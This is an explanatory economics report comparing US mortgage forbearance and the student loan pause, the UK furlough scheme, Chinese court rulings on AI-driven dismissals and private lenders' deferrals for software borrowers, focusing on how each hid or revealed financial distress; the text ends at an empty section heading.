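The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, enacted on 27 March 2020, gave most US mortgage borrowers the right to pause their payments and automatically paused payments on federal student loans. About three-quarters of the borrowers who paused a mortgage had left forbearance by May 2021, and no wave of foreclosures followed. The student loan pause lasted 43 months, and 3.6 million borrowers defaulted in late 2025 and early 2026.

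### What the law paused

About two-thirds of US mortgage debt has federal backing, from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy loans from lenders, or from federal agencies that insure loans. Before the pandemic, lenders granted forbearance case by case and usually wanted proof that the hardship was real and temporary. Under the CARES Act, a borrower with a federally backed mortgage only had to contact the servicer and say that the pandemic had caused a hardship. The servicer could not ask for documents or add fees, penalties or extra interest. Borrowers could use this right until September 2021. The act also banned foreclosures on these loans for 60 days, and the government repeatedly extended the ban, which ended on 31 July 2021.

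The CARES Act automatically paused payments on student loans held by the Department of Education, which holds about 90 percent of all student loans, and cut their interest rate to zero, at first until September 2020. People with private student loans, car loans, credit cards or mortgages without federal backing had no right to a pause under the act and had to negotiate with their lenders.

The act also limited what lenders could tell the credit bureaus, whose records determine people's credit scores. If a borrower was up to date on any kind of consumer loan and the lender agreed to a pause, the lender could not report the skipped payments as late. Someone who paused a mortgage in April 2020 and paid nothing for a year would still look like a reliable borrower to a car dealer checking the credit file.

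The fullest account of what happened next is *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, by Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021). They used a random 10% of the credit files held by the credit bureau Equifax, covering more than 20 million people. They counted a loan as paused if it was coded as in forbearance or deferment, if the lender had accepted partial payments or changed the terms, or if the borrower owed money but had no payment scheduled.

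| March 2020 to May 2021 | Mortgages | Student loans | Car loans | Credit cards and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that entered forbearance (million) | 6.3 | 68 | 11 | 62 |
| Value of those loans ($ billion) | 1,400 | 655 | 198 | 125 |
| Payments skipped ($ billion) | 31 | 45 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Loans in forbearance in an average month (percent) | 4.3 | 85.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Loans recorded as late in an average month (percent) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

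In total, 72 million people skipped $86 billion of payments. Fewer than 10 percent of eligible mortgage borrowers took forbearance, and about a quarter of those who did kept paying anyway. These borrowers treated forbearance as a line of credit they could draw on if things got worse.

Speed mattered because the economy lost 22 million jobs between February and April 2020, compared with just under 9 million over two years after the 2008 crisis. Calabria (2023), who then ran the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, notes that unemployment benefits were slower because applicants must keep proving that they qualify. Noel (2021), in *Discussion*, explains that the mortgage relief programme that followed the 2008 crisis also demanded strict documentation to keep out people who did not need help, and so kept out many who did. By Noel's estimate, CARES Act forbearance gave borrowers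 three times as much immediate relief as the earlier programme for less than 15 percent of the cost.

### How to count defaults that did not happen

To estimate how many borrowers would normally have fallen behind, Cherry and colleagues first measured how late payments had moved with the economy between 2006 and 2017. Their model has this form:

chance of being late = β₀ + β₁U + β₂H + γ₁X + γ₂(U × X) + γ₃(H × X)

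U is the unemployment rate in the borrower's state, and H is the change in house prices in the borrower's zip code. X stands for the borrower's credit score, debt relative to income, and mortgage relative to house value. The last two terms allow for the possibility that a recession hurts weak borrowers more than strong ones.

Suppose the old data show that each extra point of unemployment raises the chance of being late by 0.2 percentage points for borrowers with good credit scores and by 0.8 points for those with bad ones. Unemployment then rises by ten points in a state where three-quarters of borrowers have good scores. The predicted rise in late payment is 2 points in the first group and 8 in the second, or 3.5 points on average. Subtracting the recorded rate from the predicted rate gives the missing defaults.

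The model predicted that 6.85 percent of mortgages would be late in April 2020 and that the rate would stay above 3 percent until at least May 2021. The recorded rate instead fell from 3 percent to 1.8 percent. The gap between the predicted and recorded rates averaged 3 percentage points and peaked at about 4.5, which implies 1.5 to 2.5 million fewer defaults than predicted. A "default" in this study is a payment at least 30 days late, not the usual three missed payments, so most of these borrowers would not have been close to losing their homes.

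The higher end of this range is hard to believe. The predicted peak falls in April 2020, when unemployment peaked, but a worker laid off in late March who missed the payment due on 1 April would not have been 30 days late until May. The model does not allow for this delay because it was fitted to a period in which unemployment changed slowly. Its prediction also depends on job loss being as damaging in 2020 as in 2009, although many workers in 2020 expected to be recalled and received an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits from the end of March to late July.

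The model could also understate the gap, because it uses actual house prices. Those prices might have fallen if lenders had been foreclosing as usual, and falling prices would have produced more late payments. Even so, the average gap, which implies 1.5 million missing defaults, is a safer guide than the peak.

### Forbearance or income support?

The government also sent most households stimulus checks, raised unemployment benefits and lent small firms money to keep their staff. Any of these could have kept households paying their mortgages, so the lack of defaults alone is not evidence that forbearance worked.

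Cherry and colleagues first compared states. Each extra $100 of payments that residents skipped in forbearance was associated with about $67 less in late payments, relative to the model's prediction. Each extra $100 of other aid was associated with only about $3 less. Among the other programmes, unemployment benefits were the most closely linked to fewer defaults than predicted, while stimulus checks were not linked to fewer defaults.

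This comparison overstates how effective forbearance was relative to the other three programmes. Forbearance reduces recorded delinquency directly because lenders are not allowed to report the skipped mortgage payments as late, whereas people spend benefits on food and rent as well as debt. The other three programmes also cost about $1.5 trillion, so even a small effect per dollar could have prevented many defaults.

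A better test compares borrowers whose loans were just below and just above the size limit for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy, which was $510,400 in most of the country in 2020. Borrowers below the limit generally had a right to forbearance, while those above it needed the lender's agreement. Both groups could claim the same unemployment benefits, so income support is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

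Among mortgages within 5 or 10 percent of the limit, those below it were 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in forbearance and had 0.6 to 0.7 points more missing defaults. Before the pandemic, forbearance had been slightly more common above the limit, so the law probably caused the difference.

These estimates imply one missing default for every 2.4 to 3 loans in forbearance. If the same ratio held for all mortgages, the 4.3 percent of loans in forbearance in an average month would explain 1.4 to 1.8 points of the 3-point gap, or about half. The rest would be due to income support or to the model overpredicting late payments. The true share could be higher, because people with half-million-dollar mortgages were probably less likely to need the relief than the average borrower.

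Forbearance was only about a third more common among borrowers with a legal right to it than among those without one, so Cherry and colleagues conclude that private lenders would have granted roughly three-quarters of it anyway. Wachter doubts this, because the law may also have changed how lenders treated borrowers it didn't cover. Federal rules gave every lender a ready-made procedure, and a large bank that granted relief on federally backed loans but refused it to its own customers would have risked its reputation.

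Loans made by nonbank lenders were 1.6 to 2 percentage points less likely to be in forbearance than similar bank loans, although the same law gave all these borrowers a right to it. Still, most people who needed relief seem to have found it. More than 80 percent of borrowers who missed a payment in the first three months enrolled in forbearance, according to an excerpt in The Unassuming Economist's *Lessons Learned from Housing Policy during COVID-19*.

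### Which figures went dark

Credit files in 2020 made household finances look unusually strong. Recorded delinquencies fell on every major type of consumer debt, the average credit score in the Equifax sample rose from 701 to 711, and foreclosures fell to a record low.

The data that servicers send to mortgage investors still counted paused loans as late, because investors had to know which payments had not arrived. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used these data. The Mortgage Bankers Association's survey also counted paused loans as late. Forbearance was easy to count too. The share of mortgages in forbearance rose from 0.6 percent before the pandemic to nearly 7 percent in June 2020, far above the peak of just over 2 percent after the 2008 crisis.

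Combining the forbearance and delinquency figures recovers much of what the credit files left out. In an average month, 4.3 percent of mortgages were in forbearance, and three-quarters of those borrowers, or 3.2 percent of all borrowers, skipped their payment. Another 1.5 percent were recorded as late. The total, 4.7 percent, is close to the model's predicted average of about 4.5 percent. The match is partly luck, since some people who skipped payments could have afforded them, but borrowers did stop paying at roughly the rate expected from past recessions.

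Borrowers had to ask for mortgage forbearance, which made it a useful signal of hardship. Requests were more common in counties with more unemployment claims and COVID-19 cases, and people with low credit scores were over four times as likely to be in forbearance as those with excellent scores. An official without delinquency data could have used the requests to find the counties in most trouble.

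Mortgage borrowers had to ask for forbearance, but student loans were paused automatically, so the pause didn't show which borrowers needed it. The share of student loans in forbearance or deferment jumped from about 50 percent, many of them owed by people still in college, to well over 90 percent in April 2020, and stayed there whether or not the borrowers had jobs. Cherry and colleagues think that making people ask also directed mortgage relief to those who needed it most. Noel sees an advantage in automatic relief because it doesn't depend on a servicer answering the phone.

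### How borrowers left mortgage forbearance

By May 2021, more than 4 million of the roughly 6 million people who had paused a mortgage had left forbearance. Cherry and colleagues had data on how more than 2.6 million of them left. The categories below overlap because a borrower could, for example, leave with both a larger balance and a higher monthly payment.

| Outcome | Share of those leaving (percent) | Average months in forbearance | Average credit score |
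|---|---|---|---|
| Owed nothing | 37 | 4.3 | 684 |
| Repaid everything within two months | 15 | 4.7 | 680 |
| Paid off or refinanced the loan | 4 | 4.1 | 716 |
| Higher monthly payments | 45 | 5.4 | 674 |
| Larger balance | 24 | 6.3 | 640 |
| Loan modified | 7 | 6.0 | 604 |

About half of them therefore needed only short-term help, or none. Economists worried about the 1.7 million still in forbearance, of whom 1.1 million were skipping payments. They were more likely to live where unemployment had risen most. Cherry and colleagues expected those with long pauses to owe an average of $14,200 in missed mortgage payments by September 2021, or 3.4 months' income.

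Few borrowers in forbearance could have repaid a year of missed mortgage payments at once. If the servicer added those payments to the mortgage instead, the study estimated that the monthly bill would rise by only $90 to $120. One of the economists warned, in the Brookings Institution's summary of Cherry and colleagues, that without a clear rule, lenders would treat borrowers differently and some would foreclose.

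Foreclosures had not risen by the autumn of 2021, although the federal ban had expired in July. Wachter noted that they could still rise when other consumer protections ended in January 2022. If there was a backlog, little of it is visible now. According to the New York Fed, mortgage balances were becoming at least 90 days late at an annual rate of 1.09 percent at the end of 2024. The rate was 1.29 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.52 percent a year later, which the bank still considers low by historical standards (New York Fed, 2026). About 55,000 people had a new foreclosure on their credit files in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (New York Fed, 2026).

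### Jobs and house prices

People going back to work explain much of this. In *General Discussion* (2021), a record of economists debating the study, Robert Hall noted that unemployment had already returned to about 5 percent. Steven Davis objected that the labor force had shrunk by roughly 8 million during the crisis and was still below its old level in August 2021, so many workers had not gone back to their previous jobs. Gregor Matvos, who co-wrote the study, suggested that the loss might be more lasting for the fifth of borrowers still in forbearance.

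Rising house prices allowed even those borrowers to sell their homes and repay their loans. Suppose a household owes $300,000 on a house worth $330,000 and skips six monthly payments of $2,400, raising its debt to $314,400. If prices rise by 10 percent, it can sell for $363,000, repay the lender and keep $48,600 before selling costs. If prices fall by 10 percent, a sale raises only $297,000, leaving the household $17,400 short and making foreclosure much more likely.

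US house prices rose by about 10 percent in the year after the second quarter of 2020. Low interest rates and the spread of remote work increased demand, while forbearance prevented some forced sales. Wachter cites a Federal Reserve study estimating that forbearance added 0.6 percentage points to house price growth between April and August 2020, when prices were growing by only about 1 percent. Refinancing at lower rates saved borrowers about $100 billion in payments.

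It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Sales and refinancing explain few of the exits from forbearance before May 2021, since only 4 percent of those leaving had paid off or refinanced their loans. Jobs and income support probably mattered more at that stage. House prices probably mattered most for people who could no longer afford their mortgages, because they could sell without appearing in the foreclosure figures. The low number of foreclosures is therefore weak evidence that forbearance can deal with a lasting loss of income.

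Mortgage delinquencies have since become informative again. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* reports that they rose most in low-income areas with worsening job markets.

### The student loan pause outlasts the emergency

Most mortgage borrowers had left forbearance by the time unemployment had returned to about 5 percent in 2021. But the government kept extending the student loan pause, which ended in September 2023. Most borrowers' first payment was due that October.

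The government then added a 12-month "on-ramp", during which student loan borrowers were supposed to pay but servicers did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. The on-ramp ended in October 2024, and the first late loans reached credit files in early 2025. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the share of student debt at least 90 days late rose from below 1 percent to nearly 8 percent in one quarter.

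The table shows what has happened since. The third-quarter figures come from Click2Houston's *household debt rises again driven by mortgages and credit cards* (2025) and Farrington's *Student Loan Delinquency Rises To 10.9% Even As Fewer Borrowers Fall Behind* (2026). The rest come from the New York Fed's blog and quarterly releases, including two sources cited as New York Fed (2026).

| Quarter | Student debt at least 90 days late (percent) | Debt becoming 90 days late, yearly rate (percent) |
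|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | below 1 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

Fewer loans are now becoming seriously late, but the total of seriously late loans is still growing because most borrowers who fell behind in 2025 have not caught up.

The jump in early 2025 is very weak evidence about the economy at that time, because borrowers had already been missing payments and the end of the on-ramp made those missed payments visible all at once. Even after the jump, 13.7 percent of student borrowers were at least 90 days late or in default on a loan in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 14.4 percent in the first quarter of 2020.

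That similarity is misleading because fewer people had to pay in 2025. More than 20 million federal borrowers were not in repayment, and another 5 million had a required payment of zero. Among those with a payment due, 23.7 percent were behind nationally and 44.6 percent in Mississippi. The national share was higher than before the pandemic.

### Lenders relied on inflated credit scores

About 5.6 million borrowers newly appeared as delinquent in credit files in early 2025. Some 3.2 million of them already had scores below 620 and would have struggled to get new credit anyway. Scores in this group fell by an average of 74 points. The average drop was 140 points for the 2 million who had scored between 620 and 719, and 177 points for the 400,000 who had scored higher.

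Lenders had misjudged the last two groups. Before the delinquencies appeared on their credit files, many of these 2.4 million people would have qualified for a new mortgage, car loan or credit card. A car lender checking an applicant's credit file in the summer of 2024 could not have seen that the applicant had stopped paying a student loan. The lender might have made a bad loan, and the borrower might have taken on a debt that a more cautious lender would have refused.

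Mortgage forbearance carried the same risk, because skipped payments did not lower credit scores. But it was shorter, and lenders could often see in the credit file that a loan was in forbearance. During the student loan on-ramp, the government officially expected borrowers to pay, so lenders had more reason to believe that borrowers who looked current were actually paying.

Defaults came later because a federal student loan enters default only after 270 days of missed payments. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Their average credit score fell from 567 to 476.

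A score of 567 is poor, and it was recorded before any missed student loan payments appeared on credit reports. So the pause had not hidden most of these borrowers' credit risk from lenders, probably because their other debts already showed it.

### Hidden distress, confusion or policy?

About 20 percent of the borrowers who defaulted after the pause had been behind on their student loans in 2019, and another 4 percent had already been in default. For these borrowers, the pause suspended an existing problem, which returned when the pause ended.

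The others need a different explanation. Nearly 30 percent had been making their payments in 2019, and almost half had either not yet borrowed or had no payment due. Some of them may have lost income during the pause, which would have hidden the loss, while others may have run into trouble only after payments restarted. Credit files from 2019 and 2026 can't be used to separate these two groups, because nobody recorded who could have paid in between.

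A credit file does not show why a borrower missed payments. Some people may have been able to pay but did not know that they had to, or could not sort out an error with their servicer. Many who had no payment due in 2019 were probably receiving their first bills after the pause. Others may have expected the government to cancel the debt. The economist Caroline Hoxby asked in 2021 whether automatic relief would teach students that they need not repay.

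The borrowers' other debts suggest that missed letters about student loans don't fully explain the defaults, since a missed letter would give no one a reason to stop paying for a car. In early 2026, nearly 40 percent of the defaulters with car loans were behind on their car payments. Among those with credit cards, 56 percent were behind on their card payments, and among those with mortgages, 20 percent were behind on their mortgage payments. The borrowers' delinquency rates on these debts had fallen modestly in 2020.

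Confusion alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the defaults, though it may explain many. The student loan default could also have caused some of the trouble with other debts, since a damaged credit score makes it harder to refinance a car loan or transfer a credit card balance.

Government policy still distorts the figures. About 7 million borrowers had signed up for SAVE, a repayment plan that lawsuits ended. They went into forbearance during the litigation, and by May 2026 very few had started paying again. They cannot become delinquent until payments are due, so the current delinquency rate of 10.9 percent leaves out any who will be unable to pay. The New York Fed's economists think the largest wave of defaults has passed but that these borrowers could cause a second one.

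The damage to other lenders has been small so far. Borrowers who are delinquent or newly in default on student loans account for about 2 percent of people with credit files, 1 percent of mortgage debt and 2.7 percent of car loans. Derby reports that trouble across all household debt in the third quarter of 2026 was in line with the years before the pandemic.

### Why the two pauses ended differently

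Student borrowers were already further behind before the pandemic, when more than 10 percent of student debt was seriously late and only about 3 percent of mortgages were at least 30 days late. Many student delinquencies would have returned however the government had designed the pause, so the contrast with mortgages does not prove that the longer pause caused more defaults.

The automatic pause on student loans made borrowers' distress harder to see and slower to resolve than mortgage forbearance did. A mortgage borrower leaving forbearance had to agree with the servicer on how to make up the missed payments, and the servicer could modify a loan that had become unaffordable. Student borrowers had no reason to contact anyone for three and a half years, and they had no house to sell if their income didn't recover.

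The repeated extensions probably added to the problem. By 2022 the pause was no longer a response to mass layoffs, but it still hid which borrowers could pay. India's central bank made a similar mistake when it kept its relief for restructured loans in place for years after growth had recovered.

### Three dates for each debt

The law on mortgages changed on 27 March 2020, before servicers knew which borrowers were in difficulty. They found out over the following weeks, as borrowers asked to pause payments. Figures that counted paused loans as late showed a surge in late mortgages later in 2020, but credit files did not show it.

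The law paused student loans on the same day. From October 2023, when the first bills came due, servicers could see which borrowers were failing to pay. The New York Fed published the first figures showing these missed payments on 13 May 2025, 19 months later. That month, the government started collecting on defaulted loans, which it can do by taking part of a borrower's wages, but a year later it had suspended collections again.

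## The UK furlough scheme, 2020–2021: job losses kept out of the unemployment count

From March 2020 to September 2021, the UK government paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. The scheme suspended layoffs rather than debt payments, so it was not forbearance. It is relevant here because layoffs often cause households to miss payments, and because the scheme held down the unemployment rate, which the US payment pauses did not affect.

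British output fell by 27 percent between January and June 2020, compared with 6.1 percent in the 2008 recession. Yet unemployment peaked at 5.2 percent, compared with more than 8 percent after 2008. These figures come from *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023), by the finance ministry (HM Treasury) and the tax authority that ran the scheme (HMRC).

### What the state paid

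The government announced the scheme on 20 March 2020, three days before the first lockdown. Employers could put staff on furlough, a temporary leave, and claim 80 percent of their usual wages, up to £2,500 a month per person. They could also claim the employer's national insurance and pension contributions. Furloughed staff stayed on the payroll but could not work for that employer. From July 2020, employers could bring people back part-time and claim for the hours they did not work.

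The government then made furlough more expensive for employers. At first, an employer paid nothing to furlough someone earning £28,000 a year. In August 2020 the grant stopped covering national insurance and pensions, so the employer paid £197 that month. This rose to £430 in September and £664 in October as the employer also had to cover a growing part of the wage. In November the government went back to paying the full 80 percent of wages because it was tightening restrictions again. It began reducing its share again in July 2021 and closed the scheme on 30 September.

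The scheme cost £70 billion and supported 11.7 million jobs in total. HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2021) put the peak at 8.9 million jobs on 8 May 2020, about 30 percent of those eligible. The number fell to 2.4 million by the end of October, then rose to 5.1 million in January 2021.

### Why a furloughed worker counts as employed

The UK unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which covers about 40,000 households. People count as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work in the previous week or were temporarily away from a job. They count as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks. Everyone else is economically inactive.

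ONS (2020), an article by the UK's statistics office, explains that furloughed workers, like those on the French short-time scheme, would count as employed. This followed International Labour Organization guidelines, which provide the internationally agreed definitions. The rule depends on whether the worker expects to return to the job. That makes sense for a waiter whose restaurant will reopen in the summer, but the expectation may be wrong.

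From April to June 2020, 7.3 million people were temporarily away from paid work, up from 2.2 million a year earlier, according to the ONS. The unemployment rate was 3.9 percent, almost the same as the year before.

The unemployment rate stayed flat partly because of furlough and partly because many people without work did not look for a job during the lockdown, so they counted as inactive. ONS identified a group on the fringes of unemployment, made up of inactive people who might start looking for work and people away from a job without pay. This group grew by 1.03 million in one quarter, to 2.13 million. The unemployment rate would therefore have understated the damage even without the scheme.

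### An adjusted unemployment rate

In April 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, published a scenario in which unemployment rose to 10 percent. By July, unemployment peaked at 12 percent in its central scenario, more than twice the actual peak.

That difference does not measure how much unemployment the scheme hid. The scheme was then due to close in October 2020, and in the central scenario 1.3 million furloughed workers became unemployed, according to the Resolution Foundation's *OBR sets out the scale of economic and fiscal damage*. The government instead extended the scheme by 11 months. The OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report July 2020* also counted discouraged workers as unemployed, which the official rate does not.

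A more direct method is to add furloughed workers to the unemployed:

adjusted rate = (unemployed + furloughed) ÷ (unemployed + employed)

In the second quarter of 2020, the UK had 1.34 million unemployed and 32.92 million employed people, and the OBR assumed that an average of 8.4 million were on furlough. Counting furloughed workers as unemployed raises the unemployed total to 9.74 million. The labor force stays at 34.26 million because it already includes furloughed workers as employed, so the adjusted unemployment rate is 28 percent.

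The table repeats the calculation for the last quarter of 2020, when the recorded rate peaked. It uses official figures reproduced in CBI and Pertemps' *Labour market update* (2021). The furlough count comes from rightsnet's *Number of ‘employments’ furloughed under CJRS stood at 3.8 million* (2021), which gives 3.9 million in its text.

| | April–June 2020 | October–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
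| Unemployed (million) | 1.34 | 1.74 |
| Employed, including furloughed (million) | 32.92 | 32.39 |
| On furlough (million) | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Unemployment rate as first published (percent) | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Rate if all furloughed workers counted as unemployed (percent) | 28 | 17 |
| Estimated rate without the scheme (percent) | 9 | 11 |

The 17 percent is probably too high. It uses the number of jobs on furlough on 31 December, which was well above the number in October, and it treats each job as one person with no work at all. Some people had two furloughed jobs, and others were working part of the week.

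The last row shows an estimate of how many people would have been unemployed without the scheme. HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that employment would have been 5.4 percent lower without it in the second quarter and 6.6 percent lower in the fourth. The unemployment estimate assumes that everyone in that shortfall would have looked for work, which is unlikely during a lockdown.

The higher rates are a better guide to how many people had no work to do, including those whose employers would have kept them even without the scheme. The scheme reduced the official unemployment rate by at most 5 or 6 percentage points, an effect that the lower rates reflect more closely.

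### Figures that still showed the shock

Hours worked fell by 18.4 percent in the second quarter of 2020, the largest quarterly drop since records began in 1971. Vacancies fell to a record low, and in May to July there were still 453,000 fewer vacancies than a year earlier.

Tax records showed 730,000 fewer employees on payrolls in July than in March. Furloughed workers were still on the payroll, so this figure included only jobs that had been lost. From May onward, the fall came mainly from employers hiring fewer people. Furlough protected people who already had jobs but did little for those looking for one. In the second quarter, employment fell by 100,000 among people aged 16 to 24 and rose slightly among those aged 25 to 64.

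The scheme's own statistics were the most useful. Employers had to claim for their furloughed staff, so the tax authority could count furloughed jobs by day, industry and area. As with US mortgage forbearance, relief required an application, so the number of people receiving it was a measure of distress. The count was slightly too high when furlough was falling, because small claims did not give separate dates for each worker.

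Interviewers for the household survey stopped visiting homes in March 2020, and fewer people responded. The statistics office normally filled in a missing interview with the answers given three months earlier, which risked counting pre-lockdown jobs in the lockdown figures. The office was reviewing this practice by May.

The government announced the furlough scheme on 20 March 2020, before most employers had decided whom to lay off. The tax authority began receiving claims on 20 April. In May, ONS's *Labour market statistics* (2020) reported that hours had fallen sharply but employment had held up because furloughed workers still counted as employed. Published figures showed the shock after about two months, whereas the losses at American thrifts and Japanese banks took years to appear.

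### What happened when the scheme ended

When the scheme closed, 1.16 million jobs were still on furlough, including 329,000 that had been on it continuously since March 2020. Unemployment fell by 79,000 over the next three months, though some economists had feared a jump, and the number of economically inactive people rose by 90,000. Most of the workers still on furlough at the end must therefore have kept their jobs or found others.

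The scheme ended when vacancies were high, at 4.1 for every 100 employees in the last quarter of 2021, up from 2.7 in 2019. Even so, 14.0 percent of the people on furlough in the final month were off the payroll by June 2022, compared with 6.9 percent of employees who had never been furloughed. If the two rates had been the same, 83,000 more people would have been in payroll jobs. Part of this gap is probably due to the industries the furloughed people worked in. In passenger air transport, for example, 38 percent of eligible jobs were still on furlough at the end.

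In June 2022, 54 percent of everyone the scheme had ever covered were still in a job from which they had been furloughed, and 29 percent had only other payroll jobs. The remaining 17 percent were off the payroll, a slightly smaller share than among employees who had never been on the scheme.

### How many jobs did it save?

HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that the furlough scheme directly protected about 4 million jobs, roughly a third of those it supported. Australia's treasury estimated that the country's wage subsidy saved a fifth of the jobs it supported.

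One of the two British methods uses the rule that employers could claim only for staff on the payroll by a certain date. It compares workers who qualified with similar workers who did not, though some of the second group were furloughed too. In January 2021, the first group's furlough rate was ten percentage points higher than the second's, and its employment rate was 1.5 points higher. Dividing 1.5 by 0.10 implies that being on furlough raised a worker's chance of having a payroll job by about 15 points, close to the published estimate of 16.

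Many of the workers in this comparison had only recently started their jobs. In the sample for the first months of the scheme, only about two-thirds had been on a payroll in January 2020. Employers often lay off new recruits first, so applying the result to all furloughed workers may exaggerate the number of jobs saved. But the method leaves out jobs at firms that would have closed without the scheme. The second method, a survey of employers, gave an estimate of 4.4 million, but it depends on employers' guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

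### Did furlough hold workers in weak firms?

Between March 2020 and September 2021, employment grew faster at productive firms than at unproductive ones, by about 4 percentage points among firms that used furlough and 8 points among those that did not. This suggests furlough slowed the movement of workers to more productive firms, though the pandemic had also hit the two groups differently. HM Treasury and HMRC conclude that the effect was small, partly because employers had to pay more as the scheme went on.

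The taper also showed which jobs employers thought had a future. When furlough was free, employers had little reason to lay off workers they didn't expect to need again. Keeping those workers on the scheme made much less sense once it cost £664 a month each.

Studies of earlier schemes are less reassuring about longer use. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that Italian short-time work saved jobs during the slump after 2008 but also kept workers in less productive firms, and that the employment gains did not last after the subsidy ended. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) found that the French scheme saved jobs at firms whose revenue had collapsed, but that firms with milder losses mostly received subsidies for jobs they would have kept anyway.

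### If the job will not return

The case for furlough is that finding new work takes a long time. In normal times, about 97 percent of employed people in the UK are in work three months later, but only 28 percent of unemployed people are. Keeping a waiter employed by a closed restaurant spares the waiter a slow job search and lets the restaurant reopen quickly.

Suppose instead that a company automates its invoicing and no longer needs an accounts clerk who earns £28,000. A year of furlough would cost the state £22,400 in wages alone, and the clerk would still have to find another job afterwards. A clerk who started looking at once, with a 28 percent chance of finding work each quarter, would have about a 73 percent chance of finding it within a year. That chance would probably be lower if AI had displaced many clerks at the same time, and the clerk would then also lose less by delaying the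 search.

The clerk needs an income, but the state could pay the same money after a layoff. The clerk could then take any job without giving up a position that no longer exists in practice, and would be counted as unemployed if looking for work. The employer has a weaker claim to help than a closed restaurant because it still has customers and has cut its costs.

Hours worked would still fall if the government furloughed clerks like this one. But in 2020 everyone knew why hours were falling. In an AI labor shock, officials would also need to know whether the employer expected the work to come back, so the government would have to ask employers this as part of a furlough scheme and publish the answers.

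### Chinese courts limit dismissals over AI

A government can also discourage layoffs by making employers pay for them. Chinese courts have recently made some companies pay when they replaced a worker with AI.

The best-known case concerns Zhou, who checked AI-generated text for a technology company in Hangzhou. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Zhou for refusing a move to another post and a cut in monthly salary from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. Chinese law allows dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out, but the courts held that saving money with AI did not qualify. They ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*.

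In an earlier Beijing ruling, the judges similarly called the adoption of AI a voluntary business decision, not an unforeseeable event, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese court blocks companies from firing workers to replace them with AI*.

The rulings do not ban AI layoffs. In a Guangzhou case, a company abolished a graphic designer's post, arguing that AI could do the work. It lost, partly because it could not show that it had seriously discussed another post with the designer. But the judge said that whether AI counts as a major change depends on the case, including whether the employer could neither foresee nor control the technology's effect on the job (央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), from China National Radio's news site). One judge in the Hangzhou case said that AI could not yet substantially replace human workers, so courts could reach different conclusions as AI improves.

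The law may also change. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports that China's cabinet said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive legislation. The central government is pushing companies to adopt AI, and Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, describes workers as still vulnerable. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the valid grounds for economic dismissal, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*.

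Limits on dismissal could hide an AI labor shock more than furlough hid the pandemic's job losses. If a company keeps a worker to avoid paying dismissal compensation, the worker may still report full hours, and the government has no wage-support claim to count. If employers respond by hiring less, the first signs would probably be falling vacancies and rising unemployment among young people.

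## Loans to software companies, 2025–2026: lenders defer payments as AI threatens borrowers

Private lenders in the United States have let a growing number of struggling companies put off interest and repayments, without any government order. This keeps many troubled loans out of default figures that use a narrower definition. It is happening just as AI threatens software companies, which are among these lenders' largest borrowers. But most of the distress so far seems to come from high interest rates and too much debt, and software companies default less often than other borrowers.

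### Why private lenders liked software

Private credit mostly means loans that investment funds, not banks, make to companies. Pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals provide the money, and an asset manager decides whom to lend to. The market was worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Borrowers are typically mid-sized companies with low credit ratings, and many are owned by private equity firms. A borrower's debt is often five to six times its annual operating earnings, and the interest rate usually moves with the Federal Reserve's.

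Companies that sell software by subscription looked like ideal borrowers because their customers paid regularly and found it expensive to switch to a rival. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (Bank for International Settlements (BIS), 2026) reports that loans to such companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19 percent of all direct loans.

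Lenders loosened their terms as they competed for this business. Tzanetos (2026), in *SaaS and AI Concentration in Private Credit*, explains that many software loans have covenants, or conditions, based on the borrower's revenue rather than its earnings. If a company has $50 million of revenue and its costs rise from $45 million to $55 million, it goes from a profit to a loss but still meets a covenant that requires $50 million of revenue. Such loans usually switch to an earnings test later.

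In early 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, writes that the launch made investors fear that companies would use AI to build their own software and cancel expensive subscriptions. Many subscriptions also charge per user, so a customer that replaced some staff with AI would pay for fewer users. Tzanetos considers general office tools, such as project management software, more exposed than specialized products that customers in regulated industries rely on.

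### Three ways to avoid a missed payment

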